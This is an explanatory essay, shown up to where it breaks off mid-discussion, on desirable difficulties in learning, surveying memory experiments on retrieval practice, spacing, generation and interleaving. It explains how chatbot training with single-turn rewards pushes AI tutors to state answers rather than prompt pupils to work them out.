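# Desirable difficulties and the training of AI tutors that withhold answers

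## What desirable difficulties are and how a chatbot learns to answer

A desirable difficulty is a condition that makes practice harder or slower but improves later retention or transfer. Transfer means applying what one has learned to a problem one has not practised. Examples of desirable difficulties include recalling a lesson instead of rereading it and spreading practice over several weeks. The idea comes from Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork, psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles. Pupils now take schoolwork to chatbots, and companies train those chatbots to raise a numerical score. Some researchers have tried to change the score so that a chatbot withholds a complete answer when doing so helps the learner.

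A pupil types 3x + 7 = 22 into a chatbot and asks for the solution. If the chatbot replies "x = 5", the pupil copies down the 5 and finishes in under a minute. If it instead asks what the pupil could subtract from both sides first, the pupil has to spot the 7, get to 3x = 15, and then see that one more step remains, perhaps after a false start dividing 22 by 3. This takes longer, and the pupil may well find it annoying.

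If the teacher collects the homework that evening, the telling tutor looks better, because its pupil has a clean, correct answer while the other pupil has crossings-out and possibly no answer. A week later the teacher sets 4x + 9 = 33 in class, with phones away. Each pupil now has to decide what to do first. Only the other tutor's pupil has practised deciding that, so the other tutor may well look better this time.

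Psychologists use two words, performance and learning, for what the teacher saw on those two days. *Learning Versus Performance*, a review by Nicholas Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) of the evidence for this distinction, defines performance as temporary fluctuations in what a person can do, measured during practice or just after it, and learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer. An observer can see performance directly but has to infer learning, usually from a test taken without help after a delay or in a new setting. Homework done with the telling tutor is poor evidence even of the pupil's performance, because the chatbot did all of the algebra.

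Soderstrom and Bjork trace the distinction between learning and performance to experiments around 1930 in which rats explored mazes without reward. The rats showed little sign of improving, but they turned out to know the way as soon as the experimenters put food at the end. Learning theorists needed separate words for what the rats had learned and what they had so far shown. The equation raises the opposite worry, that a pupil can give a correct answer and learn very little.

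### What "desirable" leaves out

Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in two book chapters in 1994. In one of them, *Memory and Metamemory Considerations in the Training of Human Beings*, he argued that methods that speed up progress during training can fail to support later performance, while methods that seem to get in the trainee's way can help it. He had just spent six years chairing a US National Research Council committee on techniques for enhancing human performance. Elizabeth Bjork came to the subject through her office hours, where students complained that they had studied hard for an exam and still done badly.

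Bjork and Bjork's essay for students, *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, lists four desirable difficulties. A learner can vary the conditions of practice, mix topics instead of finishing one before starting the next, space out study sessions, and use tests as a way of studying. Testing is closely related to the generation effect, which is that people remember what they produced better than what they were given to read. This effect is the most directly relevant to tutors that withhold answers. Bjork and Bjork warn that when you look up something you could have worked out, or let someone tell you, "you rob yourself of a powerful learning opportunity".

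The condition "could have worked out" matters because, as the Bjorks stress, many difficulties are undesirable and stay that way. A difficulty is desirable only if it triggers the mental work that supports learning and the learner has the background to respond to it successfully. Misprinting the equation, for example, makes the exercise harder without helping the pupil learn. The asking tutor's question can be a desirable difficulty for a pupil who half remembers how to rearrange equations, but an undesirable one for a pupil who doesn't know what "both sides" refers to. A tutor therefore has to find out what a pupil already knows before it can judge how much difficulty is right for them.

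Three decades later, in *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, Bjork and Bjork (2023) admit that they have sometimes regretted the phrase "desirable difficulties". Students don't find difficulties desirable, and instructors may conclude that adding any difficulty to a lesson will improve it. An engineer could just as easily make the instructors' mistake by assuming that a chatbot teaches better if it refuses to answer.

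### How a language model learns to answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. In the first stage of training, engineers feed the model an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The resulting model contains a lot of information but doesn't behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages, gives the example of asking such a model for the capital of France. The model might continue the pattern with another question, "What is the capital of Germany?" Given 3x + 7 = 22, it might produce another exercise instead of a solution.

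The next stage is instruction tuning, in which the model still learns to predict text, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies. Engineers usually score only the predictions of the replies, so that the model learns to write them and not to imitate the people asking. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method ChatGPT largely followed, needed roughly ten thousand such pairs, by Lambert's account, and the later open model Tülu 3 about a million. After this stage, the model answers the question about France with "Paris".

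The next stage is reinforcement learning, which requires no ideal reply to copy, only a way to score whatever the model writes. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that learns by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. It reads the temperature and turns the heater on or off, earning 1 point when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random, but the choices that earn more points become more frequent, and eventually it settles on something like "on below 70, off above". The points are the reward, which reinforcement learning trains a system to increase, and the rule for choosing is the policy. A chatbot's policy is its rule for choosing what to write next, and training adjusts that rule.

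Write x for the prompt, y for the reply, r(x, y) for the reward and π for the policy. Training then looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · D(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, D measures how far the policy has moved away from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Engineers often include this second term because a model trained only to maximise reward can drift into odd behaviour that happens to score well. The penalty also affects tutoring, because the starting model has already learned to follow a request with an answer, and the penalty discourages large departures from that habit.

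The reward usually comes from either human preferences or a checkable result. In the first case, people compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and engineers train a separate reward model to predict these choices so that it can score millions of new replies. In the second, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, or it runs the model's code against a set of tests.

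When the reward depends on a checkable final answer, the tutor that replies "x = 5" scores 1. The tutor that asks "What could you subtract from both sides first?" scores 0 because its reply contains no final answer. A common training method has the model write several replies to one prompt and compares each reply's reward with the group's average. If two of four replies state the answer and two ask the question, the average is 0.5. The answers score above it and the questions below it, so the update makes answering more likely and asking less likely, even if nobody decided that questions are bad.

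Training on human preferences leaves more room to reward replies that withhold the answer, because a company can tell its raters to look for good teaching. But without such instructions, a rater comparing two replies to a request for a solution has an obvious reason to pick the one that contains it.

The length of the exchange being scored also matters. In the standard setup that Lambert describes, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, and the reply does not affect which prompt comes next. A tutor's question has value only because of what the pupil does with it, but the pupil's next message falls outside the episode, as does next week's lesson.

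Researchers who build tutors give much the same explanation. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) attributes the habit partly to the text that models first learn from, which leans heavily towards questions followed by answers. It also attributes it to single-turn rewards, which favour immediate helpfulness, so a question that helps several turns later lowers the model's reward when it should raise it. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same Zurich group, likewise describes language models as optimised for answering rather than teaching. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which covers writing and coding assistants as well as mathematics, attributes chatbots' tendency to produce a draft when they should first ask what the user wants to single-turn rewards. All three papers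 offer this explanation as the motivation for a new training method, and none follows a commercial chatbot through its training to see which stage produced the habit. Still, the explanation fits how the rewards are calculated, and it would be surprising if it were badly wrong.

Developers can reward a model after many steps instead of after a single turn, and by 2026 they also did this to train agents for long coding tasks. But a later reward doesn't necessarily reward teaching. When the reward comes from software tests, for example, the score doesn't depend on whether the user understood the program or even looked at it.

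Giving the answer is often the right response. Many people who type an equation into a chatbot want the value of x because they are splitting a bill or checking a spreadsheet, and a counter-question would waste their time. But a pupil's request can look exactly the same as theirs.

### Scoring a whole conversation

Rewarding a tutor for what happens after it speaks requires someone to reply. Reinforcement learning needs far more conversations than any school could provide, so researchers use a simulated student, a second language model that takes the learner's place during the tutor's training or testing. Wu and colleagues create their simulated users by instructing a model to play the part. Macina and colleagues use a small model without giving it a role and let it make its own mistakes. They also freeze it, which means that training never changes it, so the tutor can raise its reward only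 by writing something different. The tutor receives the reward once, at the end of the conversation.

Anyone who scores conversations in this way has to watch for answer leakage, which is when the tutor states the solution or leaves the pupil almost nothing to work out. "x = 5" is leakage on any reading. So is "subtract 7 to get 3x = 15, and what is 15 divided by 3?", because the pupil only has to recall a times-table fact. Macina and colleagues say such moves give away the solution when they reduce the remaining work "to a triviality", though what counts as trivial is a matter of judgement. Even the asking tutor reveals part of the solution, since its question tells the pupil that subtraction comes first, and that is a large part of the problem for a pupil who was stuck only on choosing the first step.

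A reward based on the Bjorks' principle would have to go up when the learner does useful work and stay low when the tutor does that work instead or merely gets in the way. It would also have to be calculated at the end of a simulated conversation, days or weeks before the test that defines learning.

Even if someone manages that, a model trained on such a reward might not make people learn more, because the training changes only what the model writes, while learning depends on the learner's effort. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward a tutor for how often a simulated student can solve the problem once the conversation ends. They note that a true measure of learning would be a delayed test of transfer, and that they had not tried their method with real students. In the example, their reward resembles the homework on the evening it comes in, and it doesn't measure whether the pupil can solve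 4x + 9 = 33 a week later with no chatbot to ask.

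## Memory experiments on retrieval, spacing and generation

A study method that looks better a few minutes after practice can look worse a week later. *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006) showed this with 120 undergraduates at Washington University in St. Louis and two short prose passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters. Each student read both passages for seven minutes apiece, then spent seven minutes rereading one and another seven writing down everything they could remember of the other. The sheet they wrote on showed only the passage's title, and nobody corrected their answers. Recalling something from memory in this way, instead of reading it again, is called retrieval practice.

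The final test came five minutes, two days or a week later. Roediger and Karpicke had divided each passage into 30 ideas, and they counted how many each student recalled. After five minutes, students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. After two days, they recalled less of the reread passage than of the practised one, 54% against 68%, and after a week the scores were 42% and 56%.

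In a second experiment, 180 students each spent four periods on a single passage. One group read it in all four periods, another read it in three and recalled it in the last, and a third read it in one and recalled it in the other three. The students also rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Practice | Times read | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week | Expected memory (1–7) |
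|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 83% | 40% | 4.8 |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 78% | 56% | 4.2 |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 71% | 61% | 4.0 |

Of the 30 ideas, students who only read (top row) could produce about 25 after five minutes but only 12 after a week. Students who recalled three times (bottom row) produced about 21 and then 18. Judged by the five-minute test alone, reading would have looked like the best method, though it led to the lowest recall after a week. The first group lost (83 − 40) / 83, or 52%, of its five-minute score, and the second lost (71 − 61) / 71, or 14%. Each student took only one final test, so these losses compare different people, with 30 students for each combination of method and delay. But the difference between the two groups after a week was large, at 1.26 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely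 scores spread).

Karpicke (2025) explains in *Retrieval-based learning* that rereading has a built-in advantage on the early test. Students who reread see the whole text again, while students who recall revisit only the parts they can produce, which here was about 70% of the passage. In the second experiment of the 2006 study, a reading period lasted 5 minutes and a recall period 10, so the students who recalled three times spent 35 minutes on the passage and those who only read spent 20. Karpicke's review describes these total times as equal, but some of the benefit of recall may have come from the extra time. In the first experiment, every period lasted 7 minutes, and recall still had a 14-point advantage after a week.

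### Practising what you already know

Karpicke and Roediger (2008), in *The Critical Importance of Retrieval for Learning*, asked whether it is worth practising something after getting it right once. Forty undergraduates (a figure from the paper's supporting online material) learned 40 Swahili words with their English translations, such as *mashua* ("boat"). They alternated between studying the list and taking a test on it, four times each. One group studied and took tests on every word throughout. In the other three groups, once a student recalled a word correctly, the experimenters dropped it from further study, from further tests, or from both, depending on the group.

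All four groups learned the list equally fast, and by the end nearly every student had recalled every word at least once. Each group expected, on average, to remember between 20 and 22 of the 40 words a week later. The two groups that had kept taking tests on every word actually recalled about 80% of them, while the other two recalled 36% and 33%. Every student in the first two groups recalled more than any student in the other two. The amount of practice can't explain the difference, because the group that dropped known words from study and the group that dropped them from tests went through almost the same number of trials (237 and 243 on average).

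Early performance in this experiment was the same with every method, whereas in the passage experiments it was higher with the less effective one. A tutor that tracked only the first correct answer would therefore have treated all four groups alike.

Karpicke and Roediger also concluded that further study does nothing once a student can recall a word, but this is probably wrong. *The Critical Importance of Retrieval—and Spacing—for Learning*, a later paper in *Psychological Science*, replicated the 2008 result but found a problem with the original design. Dropping words from a list changes how soon a student sees the remaining words again, so the groups differed in the spacing of their practice as well as its type. When a second experiment controlled for this, both testing and restudying improved learning.

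### How long to wait

The alternative to spacing is massing, or doing all the practice at once. Psychologists have studied the difference since the 1880s. *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006) is a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of 317 experiments. In 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled on average 36.7% of what they had studied in one block and 47.3% of what they had studied with a break. Spacing failed to help in only 12 of the comparisons.

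The meta-analysis by Cepeda and colleagues found no short-term benefit from massing, although Bjork and Bjork, like many other writers, hold that there is one. Even when the test came less than a minute after study, spaced material did better, by 50.1% to 41.2%. Part of the reason is that Cepeda and colleagues counted an item as massed only if it stayed in view without an interruption of a second or more, so a student who went through a list of 20 words twice in a row was already spacing. By that standard, most cramming is spaced practice with very short gaps.

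The older experiments were little use to a teacher deciding whether to return to a topic next week or next month. Cepeda and colleagues found that about 80% of comparisons between shorter and longer gaps used a final test within a day of the last study session, and only 4% used one more than a month later. Several of the same researchers therefore ran a much longer experiment, reported in *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda, Vul and colleagues, 2008). They recruited 1,354 people online and taught them 32 obscure facts, for instance that Norway is the European country that eats the most spicy Mexican food. Everyone practised until they had answered each question correctly once. After a gap of between zero and 105 days, they went through the questions twice more and saw the right answer after each attempt. The final test came 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after this review.

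Everyone got the same two rounds of review. Some well-known earlier studies had instead let people keep reviewing until they got everything right. People forget more over a longer gap, so in those studies the people with longer gaps got more practice as well as more spacing.

| Days from review to test | Best gap of those tried | Best gap estimated from the curve | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
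| 7 | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

The best gap therefore grows with the retention interval, the time between the last practice and the test, but it grows more slowly than the interval does. It was about 43% of a one-week interval and 8% of an interval of nearly a year. For a test next week, the benefit of good timing was also fairly small. Cepeda and colleagues fitted an equation to the results that makes the trade-off easier to see. If g is the gap in days and t is the number of days from review to test, then:

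recall = A × (bt + 1)^(−R)

A = p + (1 − p) × e^(−ag)

R = 1 + c × [ln(g + 1) − d]²

A is recall immediately after the review, R is the rate of forgetting afterwards, and the small letters other than g and t are constants. With the constants that fitted the data (a = 0.017, b = 0.011, c = 0.092, d = 3.453 and p = 0.76), a longer gap lowers A from 1 towards 0.76, because people have forgotten more by the time of the review. But it also slows later forgetting at first. R falls from about 2.1 with no gap to its minimum of 1 at a gap of roughly a month, then slowly rises. A short gap is best for an early test, because there is little time to forget and A matters more, while R matters more for a distant test. The equation gives 23 days as the best gap for the 350-day test. Cepeda and colleagues note that other equations fit nearly as well, so the constants shouldn't be taken as facts about memory.

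Scheduling practice well therefore requires knowing or guessing when the learner will need the material. If the date is uncertain, a gap that is too long is probably safer than one that is too short. In an earlier laboratory study by the same group, with 150 people and a test six months after the review, a one-month gap worked best. Shorter gaps did much worse and longer ones only slightly worse.

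Most of this evidence concerns facts and vocabulary, and the evidence for skills like algebra is weaker. Cepeda and colleagues' meta-analysis cites Moss's 1996 review of 120 articles, in which more than 80% of studies of verbal learning and of motor skills favoured spacing. Only a third of the studies of intellectual skills, such as mathematical computation, favoured spacing, and half found no effect.

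### Producing the answer yourself

In retrieval practice, the learner has already seen the answer. A pupil who asks a chatbot to solve 3x + 7 = 22 has usually never seen the solution, so the closer parallel is the generation effect. Slamecka and Graf named the effect in *The Generation Effect* (1978). Earlier experiments had often let people choose their own words, which might simply have been easier to remember. To have everyone end up with the same words, Slamecka and Graf gave some students a rule, a cue word and a first letter. Under the rule "synonym", for example, *rapid* and *f* led to *fast*. Other students read *rapid* and *fast* together on a card. Both groups said both words aloud.

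In the first experiment, 24 psychology students at the University of Toronto went through 100 such cards and then tried to pick out each response word from a set of three. Those who had generated the words recognised significantly more of them and were more confident in their choices. The advantage appeared under all five rules, which included opposites and rhymes, whether or not the students worked at their own pace. In a second experiment, 12 students each generated some words and read others, and knowing that a test was coming made no difference. In a third, with 24 students, Slamecka and Graf also tested memory for the cue words. Generating *cave* from *save* helped students recognise *cave* but not *save*, which they had only read.

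These students had a great deal of help. A synonym of *rapid* that begins with *f* is easy to find, and in the first experiment they made errors on only about 6% of the words. So a learner can benefit from producing an answer even after a strong hint, though more freedom seems to help further. In *Theories of the generation effect and the impact of generation constraint*, McCurdy, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2020) analysed 310 experiments and found that the size of the effect depended on how tightly the task restricted what people could produce. Some of the experiments they review found larger benefits when people had fewer constraints. If this carries over to tutoring, a question that leaves only a times-table fact to fill in may still help, but less than one that leaves the pupil to choose a step.

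There is more serious doubt about experiments in which each person generates some items and reads others. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) found evidence that this design exaggerates the generation effect, partly because people may give the generated items more attention and the others less. McCurdy and colleagues report that the effect often disappears when separate groups do the generating and the reading, although Slamecka and Graf's first experiment found it with separate groups. A pupil whose tutor only asks questions is more like someone in a generate-only group, so the mixed experiments may overestimate what that pupil would gain. Slamecka and Graf also tested people immediately after practice, so their results are weak evidence about retention a week later.

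### Mixing topics

Psychologists call it interleaving when learners mix topics and blocking when they take one topic at a time. Bjork and Bjork describe a 2007 experiment by Rohrer and Taylor in which people learned formulas for the volumes of unusual solids, such as a cone with its top cut off. A week later, those who had practised the solids in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one solid at a time.

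In a 1979 experiment by Shea and Morgan, also described in Bjork and Bjork's essay, participants learned three patterns for knocking down small barriers quickly, with 18 attempts at each. Those who practised one pattern at a time improved faster than those who practised in mixed order, known as interleaving. Ten days later, when the patterns came in random order, the mixed-order group did far better, and the other group looked as though they had learned almost nothing. When the patterns came in blocks, the two groups performed about equally. In *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of recent research on learning, Little and Bjork (2026) consider interleaving less reliable than testing or spacing because its benefit depends more on the material and the learner.

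A difficulty is desirable when it makes performance worse during practice but improves memory later, and not all of these experiments show both effects. People who reread or block their practice do well early and badly later. In the Swahili experiment, the later benefit came without visibly worse performance during practice, and in Slamecka and Graf's, the benefit appeared immediately. The experiments share the weaker finding that performance during practice is an unreliable guide to how much someone will remember, and the method that looks better during practice is sometimes the worse one.

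In one experiment in *Learning Through Retrieval Variability* (Soderstrom, 2026), 88 students practised 24 Lithuanian words over four rounds. Some always recalled the English word from the Lithuanian, which is easier, some always did the reverse, and some switched direction halfway through. Students who finished with the easier direction generally scored higher in the last round of practice. On a test of the harder direction a day later, those who had practised only the easier one did worst. Those who had switched from easier to harder scored 0.68 standard deviations higher than those who had practised only the harder one. This last comparison needs repeating, because each group had only 22 students and Soderstrom assigned them in rotation instead of at random.

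### What learners believe

People who use these methods often misjudge how well they work. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, but they remembered the least. The students learning Swahili did not make the same mistake, but they did not foresee that the tests would matter. The groups that later recalled 80% and 33% of the words had predicted almost the same recall.

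Even after trying two ways of studying, people can misjudge which one helped them more. In an experiment by Kornell and Bjork (2008), described by Bjork and Bjork, people learned the styles of 12 painters from six paintings each. Most were better at identifying the painters of new pictures when they had seen the examples in mixed order (interleaving) than when they had seen each painter's works together (blocking). After the test, most said that blocking had helped them more. Bjork and Bjork report that in later research from the same laboratory, experimenters warned participants that blocking can feel deceptively easy and told them that 90% of people learn better with interleaving. Most participants still thought blocking had been better for them.

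Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) found a similar mismatch in introductory physics classes at Harvard. Students who worked on problems in class scored higher on a test than students who listened to a polished lecture on the same material, but they felt they had learned less. The test came at the end of the class, so the mismatch appeared within about an hour, before students had time to forget.

One plausible explanation is that people judge their learning by how practice is going. Soderstrom's data fit this explanation. Students' predictions correlated fairly well with their scores when the final test came ten minutes after practice (0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), but hardly at all when it came a day later (0.08). This is also a reason to be careful about training a tutor on its users' ratings.

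The general advice is now fairly well known. Little and Bjork describe recent survey research in which students, teachers and parents all rated self-testing and spacing above rereading, highlighting and cramming. In another survey, people thought spaced practice was more enjoyable than massed practice, but nearly half didn't recognize that it was more effective, and they did not like interleaving or believe it worked. After reading descriptions of all the schedules, Soderstrom's students preferred the ones that varied the direction of recall. So people may choose sensibly between methods in the abstract but still misjudge their own practice.

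### Getting students to space their practice

Students who know about spacing may not use it. In one study that Little and Bjork cite, students who had been taught effective strategies remembered them later but didn't use them any more than before. YeckehZaare and Resnick (2025), in *Counting days is a spacing incentive*, review similar evidence that telling students about spacing rarely changes what they do. They compare spacing to exercise, which most people believe in and many fail to keep up.

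YeckehZaare and Resnick changed the marking scheme instead. They randomly divided 143 students in a university programming course into two groups that used the same online practice tool. One group earned course points for each question, while the other earned points for each day on which they answered at least ten questions correctly, so cramming would earn very little. Students in the daily-points group practised on an average of 38.5 days, compared with 17.3 for the others, although the total number of questions was similar (415 and 393). Their final exam scores averaged 85.3%, compared with 81.7% for the other group.

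The exam difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant, but it comes from a real course exam, and the students chose when to practise. Those with low previous grades gained the most. The students with the highest grades also practised on more days under the incentive but did no better on the exam, perhaps because they were already studying well in other ways. A second trial randomly assigned 71 instructors, with more than 1,600 students, to one scheme or the other. Practice days rose from 12.0 to 17.4 per student, but the researchers had no exam scores for this trial.

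A fairly small change in what earned points moved students away from cramming, at least while the points lasted, without persuading them that spacing was a good idea. YeckehZaare and Resnick did not test whether the students kept spacing their work in later courses.

### In class, and with the answer within reach

Retrieval practice has the best record outside the laboratory. Little and Bjork conclude that quizzes and similar activities usually help in real classrooms, citing a new meta-analysis and a long series of school studies by Agarwal, McDaniel, Roediger and others. Effects are often smaller in classrooms than in the laboratory, and Little and Bjork suggest that how students study on their own partly explains this. If a teacher quizzes a class on half the material, students who care about their grades may spend their own time on the other half. That raises their scores on the unquizzed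 material, so comparing the two halves understates the benefit of the quizzes.

Results from whole institutions are harder to interpret. Bjork and Bjork describe how Florida International University's law school rebuilt its teaching around desirable difficulties and rose from about fifth in the state on the bar exam to first in seven of ten sittings. The rise is impressive because the school's entrants had weaker credentials than those at some rival schools, but there was no control group, and the school presumably changed other things too.

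Random assignment and identical materials make the laboratory experiments good at isolating causes, leaving few other explanations for a gap like 80% against 33%. The experiments get this control by using word pairs, trivia and passages of under 300 words, mostly with university students. Recalling a fact about sea otters is a different task from choosing the first step in solving an equation. Only a few of the experiments, such as the one on volumes, require people to solve problems they haven't seen.

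The experimenters also made sure that participants did the difficult task. Roediger and Karpicke's students had a sheet of paper but not the passage, couldn't ask for it back, and had no homework to finish. Cepeda and colleagues' participants worked unsupervised online and could presumably have searched for an answer, but they had little reason to, because they earned their chance of a cash prize by taking part. By contrast, a pupil with a chatbot has a reason to want the answer and an easy way to get it.

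In many of the experiments, people eventually got the answer. Cepeda and colleagues showed it for four seconds after every review attempt, and Karpicke and Roediger let students restudy the words they had missed. The experimenters withheld the answer only until the learner had tried, so these studies don't support a tutor that never gives the answer.

Even in a classroom, learners may not try to recall an answer when nobody can see whether they did. Little and Bjork describe a study of eighth-grade science classes (pupils of about 13) in which some pupils had to give their answers openly and others only had to recall them silently. The first group seemed to learn more, though the evidence is preliminary. The researchers suspected that some of the silent pupils never tried to recall anything.

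## Why difficulty helps, and when it does not

Two years before Robert Bjork introduced the phrase "desirable difficulties", he and Elizabeth Bjork published a theory of forgetting that explains why some difficulties should help. They called it the new theory of disuse, after Edward Thorndike's 1914 law of disuse, under which habits fade over time without practice. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, note that psychologists discredited this idea long ago, although most people still find it appealing. In the Bjorks' theory, the memory remains but the person loses access to it.

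### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In the theory, everything in memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something, which depends on how closely it connects with other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can recall it now, with the cues available. The Bjork Lab's *Research* page illustrates the combinations with addresses. Your current address, if you have lived there for several years, is high in both. The address of a friend you visited for the first time this afternoon has high retrieval strength but low storage strength, so you will probably forget it within days. Your childhood address may have high storage strength but low retrieval strength, so that you can't recall it but would relearn it very quickly.

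*Recency and Recovery in Human Memory* (Bjork, 2001) describes how storage strength and retrieval strength interact. Storage strength builds up with study and practice and never decreases. Retrieval strength rises and falls, and it alone determines whether a person can recall something at a given moment. High storage strength slows the loss of retrieval strength and speeds its recovery. The least intuitive assumption is that the higher retrieval strength is at the time of practice, the less practice adds to either strength.

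Suppose a pupil learns on Monday that *mashua* means "boat". A minute later the word still has high retrieval strength, so the pupil recalls it at once and gains almost no storage strength. If the pupil waits until Wednesday, retrieval strength has dropped and the word is harder to recall, but recalling it adds much more storage strength, so the pupil will lose access to it more slowly from then on. According to the theory, performance during practice reflects only retrieval strength, and massed practice raises retrieval strength quickly but adds little storage strength.

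Forgetting therefore makes further learning possible. The Bjorks also proposed that people lose access to what they have learned because they learn other things, not simply because time passes. Matuschak (2023), in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, notes that their 1992 chapter offers no evidence for this.

Some evidence supports the theory's less obvious predictions. In a 1999 experiment that Bjork describes, Liu, Bjork and Wickens had people study a list of words and then told some of them to forget it. This instruction made the list harder to recall but apparently didn't weaken what they had stored. After everyone had studied a second list, some people relearned the first. Those told to forget it caught up with those who had been trying to remember it, as would be expected if relearning adds more when retrieval strength is low. Bjork calls this support preliminary.

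A 2009 study by Kornell, Bjork and Cheung reversed the spacing effect. People read passages about several regions of the world, with details that were easy to confuse. The later details interfered with recall of the earlier passages, more so right after reading than after a longer wait. Restudying the earlier passages helped more after the short gap than after the long one. The Bjork Lab concludes that spacing usually works by making a memory less accessible, and suggests that this "accessibility principle" may be a kind of law of memory.

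### Is effort the cause?

A pupil usually has to try harder to recall something with low retrieval strength. In *Testing the retrieval effort hypothesis*, Pyc and Rawson (2009) asked whether successful recall improves memory more when it is harder. They had 129 students at Kent State University learn 70 Swahili words, with a gap of either about one minute or about six between attempts at the same word. Each word stayed in practice until the student had recalled it correctly a set number of times, from one to ten. This kept the longer gap from doing worse simply because it produced more failures.

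On the final test, 25 minutes or a week later, students recalled 54% of the words after long gaps and 30% after short ones. In the group with short gaps and a week's delay, recall was so low that students remembered words they had answered correctly ten times in practice no better than words they had answered correctly once. A second experiment, with 98 students and a test after 25 minutes, recorded how long they took to start typing a correct answer. With long gaps, they took 1.75 seconds on average and recalled 87% of the words on the test, compared with 1.44 seconds and 62% with short gaps. Each further correct recall of a word was quicker than the last and added less to the final score.

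These results fit the hypothesis, but the harder recalls also came after longer gaps, so the benefit could come from the gap. Response time is also an awkward measure of effort. When Pyc and Rawson used it to predict final scores within each group, slower answers went with lower scores in three of the four groups, perhaps because students also answer slowly when they barely know a word.

In one model that Pyc and Rawson discuss, by Philip Pavlik and John Anderson, effort does no work at all. Each practice leaves a trace that decays, and the activation m of a memory depends on the sum of what is left:

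m = ln(t₁^(−d₁) + t₂^(−d₂) + … + tₙ^(−dₙ))

dᵢ = c × e^(mᵢ) + a

Here tᵢ is the time since the i-th practice, dᵢ is how fast its trace decays, mᵢ is the activation just before that practice, and a and c are constants. If activation is high when the learner practises, the new trace decays quickly. In this model, a difficult recall is a sign that activation was low.

Hausman and Rhodes (2018) found no consensus on how retrieval improves learning and thought that only two theories specified a mechanism. In the elaborative retrieval account, searching for an answer activates related ideas, which later serve as extra routes to that answer. In the episodic context account, recalling something brings back the setting in which the person learned it and adds the present setting to the memory, so more cues can later bring it back.

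*A dual memory theory of the testing effect* (Rickard and Pan, 2017) proposes instead that a test creates a second memory, separate from the one created by studying. If people recall a proportion p of the material after restudying, and the second memory is as good as the first, they should recall 1 − (1 − p)² after a test with feedback, since either memory is enough to recall an item. For example, if they recall 50% after restudying, they should recall 75% after testing. Gupta, Pan and Rickard (2021) varied the number of times people first studied an item from one to eight, and found that the advantage of testing over restudying stayed the same. If effort were responsible for the advantage, one would expect it to shrink for items people already knew well.

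The evidence for effort is more direct for generation. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* describes experiments by Tyler and colleagues in which people remembered more after harder anagrams and sentence completions. It also mentions a rival explanation, that people attend to the harder items at the expense of the easier ones, which is close to Hirshman and Bjork's objection to mixing the two in one experiment.

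To separate difficulty from forgetting, Kornell (2025), in *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?*, made some words easier to recall without changing how long ago people had studied them. Participants first rated 48 words for pleasantness. Before each word came up again, they read a sentence that was either related to it ("The sea wave was huge" before *ocean*) or unrelated. The 77 people in the first experiment then rated the word again. The 145 people in the second tried to recall it from its first two letters and then saw the answer for two seconds.

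In the second experiment, the related sentences raised recall during practice from 31% to 61%. On a final test immediately afterwards, people recalled 50% of the words they had practised with the related sentences and 49% of the others. Kornell calculated that these data were about 24 times as likely if the sentences made no difference to learning as if practising without them had helped more. The first experiment's results were similar (48% and 46%). Kornell concludes that retrieval difficulty by itself is not a desirable difficulty and suspects that forgetting, or something that happens along with it, produces the benefit of spacing. The experiments can't confirm this because they didn't vary forgetting. A test a week later might also have given different results.

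Kornell also cites earlier work in which people learned about as much from failed attempts as from successful ones. Chan, Davis and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Magnitude of the Testing Effect Is Independent of Retrieval Practice Performance*. If this holds for schoolwork, a tutor gains nothing by making its hints vaguer to add difficulty, but it also loses little by giving a hint, as long as the pupil still has something to recall. When the tutor returns to a topic may matter more.

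### What feedback does to the advantage

*Feedback at Test Can Reverse the Retrieval-Effort Effect* (Kliegl, Bjork and Bäuml, 2019) reports a result that seems at first to contradict Kornell's. In the study, 36 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, learned 36 word pairs such as *jail* and *crook*. They then practised half of the pairs with one letter of the answer showing and half with two, without being told whether they were right. A week later they took three tests in a row, this time seeing the correct pair after every attempt.

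| Letters shown in practice | Recalled in practice (of 18) | First test, a week later | Second test | Third test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (harder) | 11.2 | 5.3 | 12.4 | 15.4 |
| Two (easier) | 13.2 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 |

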